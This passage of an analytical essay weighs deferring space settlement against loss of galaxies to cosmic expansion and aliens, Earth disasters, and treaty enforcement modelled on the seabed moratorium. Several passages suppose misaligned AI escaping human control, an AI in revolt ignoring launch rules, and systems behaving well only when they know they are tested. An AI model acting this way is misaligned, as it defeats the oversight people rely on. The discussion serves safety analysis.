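In the first scenario there is a 1% chance that humanity would meet aliens in less than 19 million years, and in the second, a 1% chance that it would do so in less than 6 million. If the meeting were 6 million years away, waiting a million years would lose 23% of the territory, while waiting a century would lose only one part in 40,000. A long reflection that lasted millions of years would therefore carry a real risk of losing space to aliens. If humanity never launched, the alien frontier would reach Earth after twice the time until meeting, about a billion years in the first row.

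### Olson's bubbles

Olson had already built models of this kind. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) uses the mathematics that physicists apply to a change of phase, in which bubbles of the new state appear at random and grow until they fill everything. In the model, the bubbles represent civilisations spreading at a fixed speed.

In his example scenario, probes travel at half the speed of light, and about one expanding civilisation appears every billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light-years across. The universe is already 88% full. A species that starts today ends up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years, about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, compared with the 20,000 that a pulse of light sent now would eventually cover. If that species' territory were a sphere, it would have taken about 840 million years to fill, so by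 the formula above each year's delay would reduce it by about one part in 560 million, which is within the range in the table.

In Olson's scenario, very early civilisations get several hundred times as much space as one that starts today, but they gain this advantage over billions of years. Olson chose the numbers for convenience and warns readers not to take the scenario as the most probable one.

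His models also show that an empty sky is weak evidence against expanding civilisations. In a faster scenario, with probes that travel at 94% of light speed and take 800 million years to transform what they reach, 98.8% of the universe is occupied, but the transformed regions are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) gives simpler formulas and again finds that humans might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if a large part of the universe is already occupied.

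Olson, however, does not share the premise that humans are very early. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances* (2015), he finds that if nobody expands, humanity arrives only slightly before the average civilisation at its stage. His 2014 model gives each planet a window of 6 billion years and leaves out small, long-lived stars, whose planets are the main reason humans appear so early in Hanson's analysis.

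### Doubts about the inference

Hanson's case depends on reasoning about what kind of observer we should expect to be, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the Columbia University astronomer Kipping shows how much the choice of theory matters. He models any self-spreading technology that stops new observers from arising where it has been. He leaves out hard steps and asks how often someone would have to launch it for it to have filled the universe by now.

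Expanding civilisations could fill much of the universe even if launches were very rare. If launches began when the universe was 4.5 billion years old and the probes travel at 10% of light speed, one launch for every million galaxies would fill half the universe. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies is enough. The share filled is 1 − e^(−X), where X is proportional to the launch rate, so ten times as many launches would raise it from 50% to 99.9%.

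Kipping then applies two rules of reasoning. Under the first, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though we were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Observers like us exist only where the technology has not arrived, whether that is nearly everywhere or a few remaining gaps. Our existence in an empty region therefore tells us almost nothing about how full the universe is.

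Under the self-indication assumption, we favour theories on which more observers exist. A higher launch rate suggests more civilisations but leaves less room for them, so their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k is a constant. This number is greatest when civilisations fill about 63% of the universe, which is not far from Hanson's estimate. Kipping treats the result as only a rough guide because he leaves out the ages of stars and how long civilisations last.

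The self-sampling argument does not refute Hanson's model, because the model uses today's date and the fact that we see no alien civilisations, as well as our existence. A 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues is a more direct threat. According to Kipping, it "forcefully challenged" the idea of hard steps in evolution. If evolution needed few of them, long-lived planets would lose most of their advantage in producing intelligent life, and humanity's date would look less odd. There would then be less need to explain that date by a deadline set by expanding civilisations.

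This doubt matters less for deferral than for astronomy. If Hanson is wrong because nobody else is expanding, waiting loses only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach.

### Quiet expanders and bored ones

Other recent papers explain the silence without fast, visible frontiers. Ivliev points out that if machine expansion is quiet, seeing no frontier is much weaker evidence that none is coming. The lower limit on expansion speed would also fail, because that estimate assumes we could notice alien regions. Hanson and colleagues accept this and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky.

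Quiet expanders might therefore be closer than grabby ones. Ivliev doubts this, since even probes moving at 1% of light speed would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years. He concludes that no old civilisation with self-extending machine industry ever arose close enough to reach the solar system. If he is wrong and small probes are already among the nearby stars, they have probably been there for a very long time, and starting settlement a century sooner would not make humanity first.

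A 2026 article by Sergey Popov, which Ivliev describes, gives a reason to doubt that civilisations will expand. Popov expects them to hand their most complex decisions to AI, and a rational AI may see no point in spreading across a galaxy if the motive was prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that a cautious AI would still want backups, because a small probe uses very little energy compared with an advanced civilisation's supply and protects against losing everything at home.

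In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) supposes that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above our own, and that the Milky Way holds perhaps 100,000 civilisations, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. In this mundane scenario, some civilisations send out probes, find others stuck at the same level, and lose interest. They also fear that self-replicating machines might turn on them.

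Corbet admits that the weakest part of his argument may be its requirement that no civilisation in the galaxy sends out self-replicating probes. Such explanations become more demanding when applied to the whole universe. By Kipping's figures, half the universe would be full by now if even one civilisation per million galaxies had made an exception long ago.

Under both explanations, humans would lose less by waiting. If aliens could expand but don't want to, the stars will still be empty when humans set out later. If technology levels off before anyone can settle other stars, humans lose nothing by waiting, because they could never have gone.

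### Is space that aliens take lost?

In the table, a galaxy counts as lost if aliens take it. A person who cares about human descendants in particular, or about human art and languages, should probably count it that way. For someone who cares about good lives whoever lives them, the size of the loss depends on what the aliens do with the galaxy.

An essay on the forum LessWrong argues for putting more effort into keeping misaligned AI out of space. Under what it calls the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because other civilisations would take most of the same resources and do about as much good with them. The essay estimates that they would take 84% of the resources and, cautiously, that they would do 90% as much good with them. Together, these estimates imply that roughly 75% of the value would be realised without human settlement.

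Only the second number matters for a short delay, since the galaxies at the border are assumed to go to aliens. If aliens use those galaxies 90% as well as humans would, the loss from waiting 1,000 years in the table's first row falls from one part in 325,000 to one part in 3.25 million.

The hypothesis also makes a bad launch worse. Suppose human settlement is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if a misaligned AI takes over, with even odds. Its expected value is 0.5, and the essay estimates that aliens would create 75% of that, or 0.375, if humans left the space alone. A misaligned AI that takes the space first therefore destroys the 0.375 that aliens would have created, as well as human prospects. By the essay's reasoning, this makes it worthwhile to keep a misaligned AI from leaving Earth even after humans have lost control of it. A deferral that held back AI-piloted probes would serve the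 same purpose.

Both percentages are weakly supported. The 84% depends on a contested theory of rational choice, which treats a person's decision as also determining what exact copies of that person do elsewhere in a vast universe. Readers who reject that step have much less reason to expect a crowded universe. The 90% rests largely on ignorance, since nobody knows whether alien or human ancestry makes a good future more likely, and the essay treats this as a reason to expect similar results from both. That is a fair starting point, but real evidence about either side would quickly outweigh it.

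*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, published on effectivealtruism.org, argues that settlement by aliens or uncontrolled AI may be worse in expectation than settlement by humans or their descendants. It adds that if the universe already contains a great deal of suffering, future people might be able to relieve it, which is another reason for humanity to survive and reach it.

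The aliens expanding towards us may be AIs rather than the species that built them. Olson notes that expansion could begin by accident, when a civilisation switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal that gives it no reason to stop at its own galaxy. If other species handle AI no better than humans do, some of those expanding towards us are AIs that escaped their makers' control.

Selection would favour reckless expanders only very weakly, if at all. A species that takes a century to check its AI loses less than a millionth of its territory in every one of the table's scenarios with aliens. Careful species could therefore hold nearly as much space as careless ones, unless their caution kept them from ever leaving.

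### Whether dangerous aliens are a reason to hurry

Stone, who worries that unplanned expansion could doom a whole galaxy, concedes that aliens might strengthen the case for expanding quickly. A civilisation that stayed small might have no say over how others behave, including those who might set off one of the galactic existential risks he describes, and it would be easier to overrun.

Waiting a few decades would make almost no difference to the power humanity gains by expanding early. If humanity waited a century and met aliens 488 million years from now, its territory would be about one part in 3 million smaller than if it had not waited. If defenders have the advantage, as Stone now thinks, the quality of humanity's defences would matter far more than this lost territory. A launch that gave a misaligned AI control of the nearby stars would leave humans much weaker when the aliens arrived,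 and perhaps with nothing to defend.

Expanding early might also stop new rivals from arising, since no other civilisation would evolve in space that humans already hold. In Olson's example scenario, though, the chance that another expanding civilisation starts within humanity's future territory is about one in 3 billion per century.

Dangers that no defence could stop, such as vacuum decay, give hardly any reason to hurry. Probes sent far enough might be safe because cosmic expansion would keep the damage from reaching them, but a century's delay would barely reduce how far they could go.

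An early launch would clearly matter only if hostile aliens were already close by. Hanson and colleagues give some reason to think they are not. They generously assume that each civilisation that never becomes grabby lasts a million years. Even so, such civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten million to one for even one to be active in the Milky Way now. In that case, almost no civilisation at humanity's stage would go on to expand across galaxies. Anyone who believes that humanity has a good chance of doing so should therefore expect the Milky Way to be empty of rivals, and can wait to settle its stars without fear of losing them to aliens.

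## The cost of waiting for protection against disasters on Earth

Until a space settlement can survive without Earth, a single disaster on Earth could kill everyone, and each year of waiting prolongs that danger. This risk is much larger than the loss of galaxies to cosmic expansion or to aliens, and it is the most serious objection to waiting.

### Settlement as insurance

Elon Musk gives the popular version of the argument, calling the settlement of Mars "life insurance of life collectively", as Deccan Herald reports. In February 2025 he described a race to make Mars self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or slow decline ends civilisation. In a conversation with the investor Larry Fink, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called consciousness "precarious and delicate" because nobody knows of life anywhere else. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la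 Luna y Marte* (2026) reports his latest idea, which is to keep a copy of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars. Deferring settlement would not stop this, because an archive cannot build anything, but the archive would help only if somebody survived to read it.

In Fortune (2026), Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics, objects that technology leaders often see a false choice rooted in Cold War fears. Those fears may explain why the argument appeals to them, but they do not show that it is wrong.

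The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb sets out the argument in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022). A disaster can end civilisation only if it reaches every group of people. It is much less likely to do so if a disaster in one group need not cause a disaster in the others, and settling space would separate the groups in this way. Gottlieb expects critics to dispute the last claim, because some dangers could cross from one planet to another.

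The argument for settling space as protection against disasters does not establish when to start. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), Gottlieb accepts that it might be better to wait for more wisdom or better technology, unless humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period. Supporters of deferral generally believe that it is, but they have AI in mind, the danger a Mars settlement would do least to protect against.

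In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that natural disasters alone will limit human survival on Earth to a "minuscule fraction" of its remaining habitable time. However, he puts the chance of extinction by asteroid at about one in 100 million a year, which implies an average wait of 100 million years, or roughly a tenth of that time. This risk is a good reason to settle space eventually but gives little reason to hurry, since a century's delay adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid.

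Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, criticizes arguments for delay. He asks, "How big delay is 'sufficient'?" and points out that anyone who wants to solve all of Earth's problems first will wait forever. He compares postponing settlement to postponing action on climate change, and calls it cowardice to leave either job to descendants on the assumption that they will be richer and can do it more cheaply, when the danger itself might leave them worse off.

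Ćirković's first complaint is a fair objection to an open-ended delay. A deferral until the governance of AI is stable at least has a stated end condition, but it is also open-ended if nobody can tell when that condition is met. His climate comparison is weaker, because he says it holds insofar as settlement reduces the risk of extinction, and supporters of deferral argue that some early launches would increase that risk.

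### Which disasters would spare Mars

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The last column of the table is a judgement about a Mars settlement that no longer needed supplies from Earth.

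| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Would it spare Mars? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless the war spread there |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Perhaps |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not |
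| All dangers, including others not listed | 1 in 6 | |

A Mars settlement would probably escape the first five dangers in the table, which have a combined risk of about 0.3%, or 2% of Ord's total. Including engineered pandemics would raise that share to roughly a fifth, so they matter most to the case for Mars.

Distance would help protect a space settlement from a pandemic. By Gottlieb's account, the Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to reach Mars in 1969, and on a voyage that long most infections would become apparent before arrival. But someone designing a disease to kill everyone could give it a long incubation period or put it in the cargo. The philosopher David Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a group that could infect every person on Earth but could not get the disease to another planet.

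Thorstad argues more broadly against the idea that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will drop and stay low. Settlement can cause that drop only if it removes the largest risks, and he thinks it mainly removes the natural ones, which were already small. He grants that people spread over many light-years might have time to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star, but he expects settlement that wide to be thousands of years away.

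On AI, Ord agrees that settlement is not enough. He thinks misaligned AI and vacuum decay are "almost completely correlated" across planets, so if either strikes one planet it will probably strike them all. In his 2024 post *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall accepts this for vacuum decay but disputes it for AI. He argues that a hostile AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from its civilisation, and some of those would cut off contact because they feared such an AI. Rendall concedes that a superintelligence might trick some of them into listening, but if there were enough settlements, only a few would have to hold out for humanity to have a long future.

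A commenter on the post objects that a killer probe does not need a receiver and would be far easier to send than a human colony, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders who saw a probe coming would have the advantage. The commenter replies that the motives need not be strange, because an AI that wiped out people on Earth to get every available resource for computing would want Pluto's resources too.

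Rendall's reply is strongest for many well-defended settlements that are far apart. It is weak for a first city on Mars, which would run on software from Earth and be in constant contact with Earth. He also suggests that some groups could survive by giving up modern technology, but nobody could do that on Mars, where people need machines to breathe.

### When protection could begin

Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers might be enough to survive on another planet. According to Gottlieb, Salotti admits that infertility, inbreeding or an accident to critical machinery could destroy a group that small. Gottlieb wants a colony that could survive losing many people and much of its equipment, so he settles on a million people. Halving that number might not save much time, because he expects the first half of the infrastructure to take far longer to build than the second.

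A Mars colony of one million people would need at least a century just to become self-sufficient in food, according to Gottlieb's reading of *Feeding One Million People on Mars* (2019), by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt. The settlers would eat plants, insects and meat grown from cells. Their farms would need about 9,000 miles of underground tunnels, each twelve feet wide and lit mostly by LEDs. That is about 53 square metres of tunnel floor per person, all of which would have to be dug, sealed, heated and powered.

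Musk's dates are much earlier. In July 2026, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported that he expected a self-sufficient city on the Moon within 10 years and thousands of people on Mars within 10 to 12. By Gottlieb's standard, a few thousand people on Mars would still depend on Earth. They might still be useful, because, as another commenter on Rendall's post points out, a colony with enough supplies to outlast a nuclear winter could send people back afterwards.

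If a self-sufficient Mars is a century away, launching now does nothing about the dangers in Ord's table, which are for this century. The cost of a deferral would come later, in the years when the settlement would have been ready and is not. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy humanity on Earth but spare Mars, and *D* the number of years by which the deferral sets the settlement back. The extra risk is about

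*q* × *D*

If the risks stay as Ord estimated them, *q* is about 0.003% a year without engineered pandemics and 0.036% with them. The last column shows the result of the break-even rule for a delay, using the range of extra risk in the same row.

| Settlement delayed by | Extra risk, without engineered pandemics | Extra risk, with them | A 50% chance of a good future must rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
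| 30 years | 0.09% | 1.1% | 50.05% to 50.6% |
| 100 years | 0.31% | 3.6% | 50.2% to 51.9% |

These thresholds are much higher than those for lost galaxies, where a century's wait required a rise to only 50.0000009%. A deferral that let engineers find a serious flaw in a probe's AI could still meet them, since Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at 10%. A deferral that achieved nothing would do real harm by delaying protection against disasters on Earth.

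The figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumptions that a Mars settlement could remedy every existential catastrophe on Earth and that each year of deferral delays the settlement by a full year. If AI made engineering ten times faster, a project started in 2050 could overtake one started now. However, AI could also make a self-sufficient Mars settlement possible within decades, and deferral would then start to reduce protection much sooner.

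It is also unclear whether anyone would build the settlement even without a deferral. Gottlieb argues that democracies are bad at projects whose benefits go to people not yet born. In one American survey, respondents valued one life saved today as much as 45 saved in a hundred years, though a more neutrally worded survey found a ratio of about three to one. NASA's share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 0.5% in 2018. Gottlieb also worries about who would persist where democracies gave up, and concludes that without changes to institutions, settlement is most likely under the conditions in which the risk of great suffering may be highest.

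### Shelters on Earth

A refuge could be built underground or in the ocean instead of on another planet. Seth Baum and colleagues, whom Gottlieb quotes, think that if the only aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, "extraterrestrial refuges are unlikely to be advantageous", mainly because shelters on Earth would cost so much less. If money for preventing disasters is limited, a Mars settlement would have to compete for it with those shelters and with cheaper projects such as finding asteroids early and deflecting them.

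Gottlieb replies that such shelters would not protect people from a massive asteroid, and that it is unclear whether they would be better than a space settlement against any threat. He also expects launch prices to keep falling. But the million tonnes of cargo in Musk's estimate would cost $1 trillion to put into low orbit at about $1,000 a kilogram, or $10 billion at SpaceX's target of $10 a kilogram. Gottlieb also argues, following Ord, that settlement is inspiring, so some of the money spent on it would not otherwise have gone to shelters.

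Ćirković accepts that refuges, food stockpiles and seed or DNA banks would help humanity last longer on Earth, but says many of them would work more efficiently in space. He adds that Earth has a single biosphere, so everything inside it shares some weaknesses.

This is true of the worst impacts, but after almost any other disaster in Ord's table, Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars. A few well-stocked shelters, isolated from one another, could also be ready within years, in time for the dangers of this century. They would be no better than Mars against a hostile AI, but they could supply most of the other protection that a deferral would postpone. It would be reasonable to ask governments that wanted a wide deferral to pay for them.

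### What a narrow or a wide deferral gives up

Deferring only interstellar probes would sacrifice almost no protection for decades. The first probes would carry machines, not people, and even at half the speed of light one would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star. Settlements around other stars would eventually be safer than Mars, because distance would cut them off from more kinds of disaster, but they would take centuries to build, so a delay of 30 years would matter little.

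Ćirković objects that Émile Torres, who expected settlers to be constantly at war, treats a Mars colony and an empire of galaxies as if they were one project. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and Ćirković calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to separate species and deadly conflict "naïve". Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can work if messages take up to about three months each way. Messages to Mars take far less time than that, while messages to the nearest star would take more than four years. On this reasoning, the settlements that offer protection soonest are also the easiest to govern.

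A deferral that covered the whole solar system would give up much more, and it could not easily exempt Mars. To protect humanity, a Mars settlement has to make everything it needs, including microchips and the machines that build its machines. The same ability makes a self-replicating probe dangerous, and the settlers could use it to build probes without permission from Earth.

Governments could let people settle Mars but stop them from becoming self-sufficient until the deferral ended. Settlers could dig tunnels, grow food and raise families while still importing chips from Earth. Afterward, they would only need to build the missing industries, so the deferral would delay full protection by less than its full length. Until then, they would depend on supply ships to survive, and they might not accept that for long.

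The wider version would also have an economic cost, which would fall on industry that can expand without supplies from Earth. Musk says of SpaceX's planned lunar factories that "it's going to happen" (Space.com, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). A factory that imported its chips could go ahead under a rule against self-replication, but it would grow more slowly. Satellites would be exempt, and Gottlieb doubts that any commercial project now in prospect needs a colony. A helium-3 mine on the Moon, for example, would need only a small outpost.

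Nobody can say with confidence how much that growth is worth. Gottlieb reports that the database Asterank values one asteroid, Davida, at more than $100 trillion, which is more than the world produced in 2020. But selling even a small part of it would drive down the price of the metals. He also cites an analysis in which a hundred small spacecraft would have to mine nearby asteroids for more than five years to break even.

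If industry beyond Earth would otherwise have grown to 1% of world output, blocking it would cost about $1 trillion for each year of deferral, minus whatever investors earned by putting their money elsewhere. Launching all the cargo for Musk's city at today's prices would also cost about $1 trillion.

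## Keeping a restriction in force and deciding when it ends

The break-even rule implies that humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting a century if everybody waited, but a state that waited alone could lose its share of the nearby stars. Members of a deferral agreement would therefore watch each other closely for cheating. They would also have to agree on when AI governance had become stable enough to end the deferral, and some would gain from ending it early.

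### Who would break it

The table scores four outcomes for five kinds of actor. The scores are invented, and a higher score is better for the actor in that row.

| Actor | Nobody launches | Only this actor launches | Only a rival launches | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that trusts its probe's AI | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| State that fears its probe's AI | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Company that expects no penalty | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
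| Company that would lose its launch licences | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI outside human control | 1 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

A state that trusts its probe's AI does better by launching, whether its rival waits (8 instead of 6) or launches (3 instead of 1). Its rival reasons the same way, so both launch and score 3, though each would score 6 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that fears its own probe will wait as long as it expects its rival to wait. Convincing leaders that a badly aligned probe would endanger them too could therefore do more to sustain a deferral than any penalty.

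A government can change the decisions of SpaceX or Blue Origin by threatening their licences, because both companies depend on repeated launches for their income. The same threat would hardly deter a firm whose founders wanted to send a single probe. An AI outside human control would prefer everyone launching to nobody launching, so it would gain nothing from mutual restraint.

William MacAskill describes a similar dilemma in an essay for Forethought about whether the United States and China could agree to slow an intelligence explosion. Each would be tempted to speed up secretly and overtake the other. He is still fairly optimistic, because spies would probably notice, and two countries that keep dealing with each other can each respond to what the other does. Physical industry is also easier to monitor than software. The United States could pledge to limit the generating capacity it adds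 each year and keep to that limit, and China could then do the same.

The scores show how much repetition helps. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, and suppose its rival waits until it sees a launch and then launches in every later period. Waiting is the better choice if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4, so a state needs to care only moderately about the future. If the rival takes *k* periods to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.4. With five periods of secrecy, δ has to be at least 0.83.

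This reasoning assumes that the rival can take away what the cheating state gained. If a fast probe secures a star permanently, the launching state scores 8 in every later period, and no value of δ below 1 makes waiting better. Repeated dealings can therefore discourage a state from building a seed factory that others can watch grow, but they do little to deter a launch once a probe is ready. The rival would have to retaliate on Earth, with sanctions or force, and would first need to be sure whose probe it was.

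MacAskill's other reason for optimism is that leaders seldom want to gamble on a new world order, and an economy that doubled every six months would be dangerous for whoever was in charge. He adds that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. This fear of upheaval should help sustain limits on industry around the Sun, which could overturn the balance of power within years. It does less to sustain limits on interstellar probes, because a departing probe would change little at home.

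### Needing the coordination it waits for

Supporters of a deferral want to wait until states can coordinate over AI, but states would already have to coordinate to enforce the deferral, by inspecting each other's cargo, agreeing on which machines are dangerous and punishing violators. States able to do all this would have less need to wait, and the deferral would probably collapse without that ability.

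The circularity is only partial, because launches are easier to govern than AI. Launches from Earth are visible and need large sites, while anyone who steals an AI model can copy it in hours. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions without inspectors. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect, and states did not finish negotiating a ban on those until 1996. A deferral could likewise start with the launches that outsiders can check.

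Proposals to delay AI itself run into the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people could build it safely, potentially for decades, and would introduce the full agreement in stages. The preamble to a draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify that every party complies. If states accepted such inspections, the same inspectors could also check payloads, but superintelligent pilots for the probes would then be decades away. A separate rule on launches would matter most if AI advanced faster than treaties could restrict it.

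Deferral would also not stop a misaligned AI, the actor that supporters of deferral fear most, because the AI would not obey a launch rule. At most, the rule could leave the AI fewer tools to seize, such as a finished seed factory waiting on a launch pad. An AI that had already defeated Earth's governments could build its own. Deferral therefore protects much better against people unknowingly launching a flawed AI than against an AI in open revolt.

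### An enforcer strong enough to stop every launch

To stop every forbidden launch, an enforcer would need access to all the relevant factories and launch sites, and weapons to use against any rocket launched anyway. An enforcer with that power could deny everyone else access to space while exempting itself. It would then hold the kind of permanent lead that a deferral is supposed to prevent.

MacAskill sees the same danger in plans that put one country or project in charge of superintelligence. He argues that even a democracy could turn autocratic once its government no longer needs human labour for its economy or army. He prefers arrangements that divide the power, such as a leading country with several competing AI companies, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a fully global project. The equivalent for a deferral is mutual inspection, in which each state would police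 its own launches and admit the others' inspectors, and nobody would control all the weapons.

Mutual inspection would miss more launches than a single enforcer. If it had a 5% chance per decade of letting a dangerous probe through, the chance of at least one failure over 30 years would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Suppose an escaped probe and an enforcer that never gives up its power are equally bad. Then even an enforcer that missed nothing would be the worse choice if it had more than a 14% chance of keeping its power permanently. Nobody can estimate either probability well, but few rulers with that much power have given it up, and some probes that got past inspectors would be slow enough for others to overtake.

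### The seabed moratorium

States have tried this kind of restraint before, with the deep seabed. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime for the seabed existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting its resources, and that nobody would recognise a claim to any part of it. The UN's voting record, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), gives 62 states in favour, 28 against and 28 abstaining. Despite the word "bound", the resolution was only a recommendation. Most of the industrial states that might have mined the seabed, including the United States, did not vote for it.

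The regime took 25 years to establish. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, came into force in 1994 and created the International Seabed Authority. The United States never joined. In 1980 Congress had set up an interim licensing programme for deep-sea mining, to last until a treaty took effect for the United States. None has, so the programme is still running 46 years later.

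For most of that time nobody wanted to break the moratorium, because raising nodules, the metal-rich lumps on the seabed, cost too much compared with mining ore on land. Demand for battery metals has since made nodules more attractive. According to GEO365, the Canadian firm The Metals Company explored part of the Pacific seabed under licences from the Authority, in partnership with Nauru and Tonga. Those licences did not allow commercial production, and the Authority has never agreed on rules that would. Its 2026 annual session again ended without them, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

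The company turned to the United States instead. President Trump signed an order promoting seabed mining in April 2025, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) revised its application rules in January 2026, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. NOAA had issued no permit for commercial mining when it updated that page in July 2026. Conservation groups sued in September after NOAA certified the company's application to explore, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A permit could lead to the first commercial mining in international waters.

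The 1969 resolution applied only beyond national jurisdiction, so it did not apply to the exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026. Those leases cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

More than half a century passed without commercial mining in international waters, which is some encouragement for supporters of a space deferral, but the main reason was high costs. Once mining looked profitable, a company tired of waiting for the international rules applied to a powerful state outside the regime instead. A company with a self-replicating probe could do the same, and would need only one launch.

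The end condition also caused trouble. A mining company could argue that the moratorium ended in 1994, when the regime came into force, and an opponent could reply that a regime without mining rules is unfinished. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium that would instead last until people know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

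### The Moon Agreement's promise

The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement promised to set up an international regime to govern the Moon's resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible", a rule that also covers the rest of the solar system beyond Earth. The treaty does not expressly forbid mining or specify who decides when that is. American negotiators insisted that companies could mine in the meantime, but opponents in the United States feared that the promise amounted to a moratorium, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

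The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 and called for the General Assembly to consider reviewing it ten years later. In 1994 the UN's space committee recommended taking no further action. Fewer than twenty states are parties today, and none of them has sent a person into space on its own rocket. Several countries now plan to mine the Moon, but the international regime that the parties agreed to set up for lunar mining does not exist.

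MacAskill's "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only after a trigger, could easily fail in the same way. A trigger like "about to become feasible" occurs just when the states closest to mining have the most to lose by admitting that it has. Any such agreement should therefore name the body that decides whether its trigger has occurred, and it will achieve little unless the states with large rockets have joined.

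### What stable governance could mean

A deferral that lasts "until AI governance is stable" needs an end condition that outsiders can check. The table proposes three tests.

| Test | Enough to pass | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of alignment | Outside testers hide faulty goals in AI systems, and developers who do not know which systems are affected find nearly all of them, several years running | A system behaves well when it may know that people are testing it |
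| Verified agreements | The leading AI states inspect each other's data centres and laboratories, and have caught and settled at least one violation | Companies make promises that they can withdraw |
| Legitimate decision procedure | A body with a published voting rule, which includes states without rockets, votes to end the deferral | One government or company announces that the other tests are met |

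The second test requires a violation because an agreement that nobody has broken is hard to tell apart from one that nobody has checked. This means that an agreement with perfect compliance would never pass. Inspectors could solve this problem by staging violations to see whether their colleagues noticed.

As of December 2026, the world fails all three tests. Developers still have no widely agreed method for aligning systems that outthink the people checking them, a gap that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledged in 2025. A probe's AI would also face situations it was not trained for.

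Agreements are no further along. No treaty lets the leading AI states inspect each other's data centres and laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents its draft as an end goal for AI governance and acknowledges that states will not adopt it soon. National laws alone would not pass the test either, because they would show only that a country could govern its own companies, which is necessary but well short of inspection between rivals.

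The third test has no candidate at all, since no international body has the job of deciding when people may settle other stars.

Passing the first test might also be less reassuring than it sounds. *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks of any pause in AI, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The usual answer is to make AI safer, but the essay argues that humans are not safe either and so cannot be relied on to build, oversee or set the goals of powerful AI. An AI that carried out its makers' bad goals would pass a test of alignment. But a deferral cannot wait until humans are wise, because nobody could check whether they were. The best available protection is the third test, which at least stops one group of makers from deciding alone.

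### Restraints that never end

The economist Robin Hanson thinks long pauses of this kind would be hard to end. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he responds to philosophers who had suggested reflecting for anything from centuries to a million years before taking irreversible steps. He argues that people's small choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that society could undo only at enormous cost. To prevent all such changes for centuries, governments would need far more control than they need to prevent a nuclear war, enough that Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

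He also expects people to get used to a static world and come to think of it as proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the pause might go on forever.

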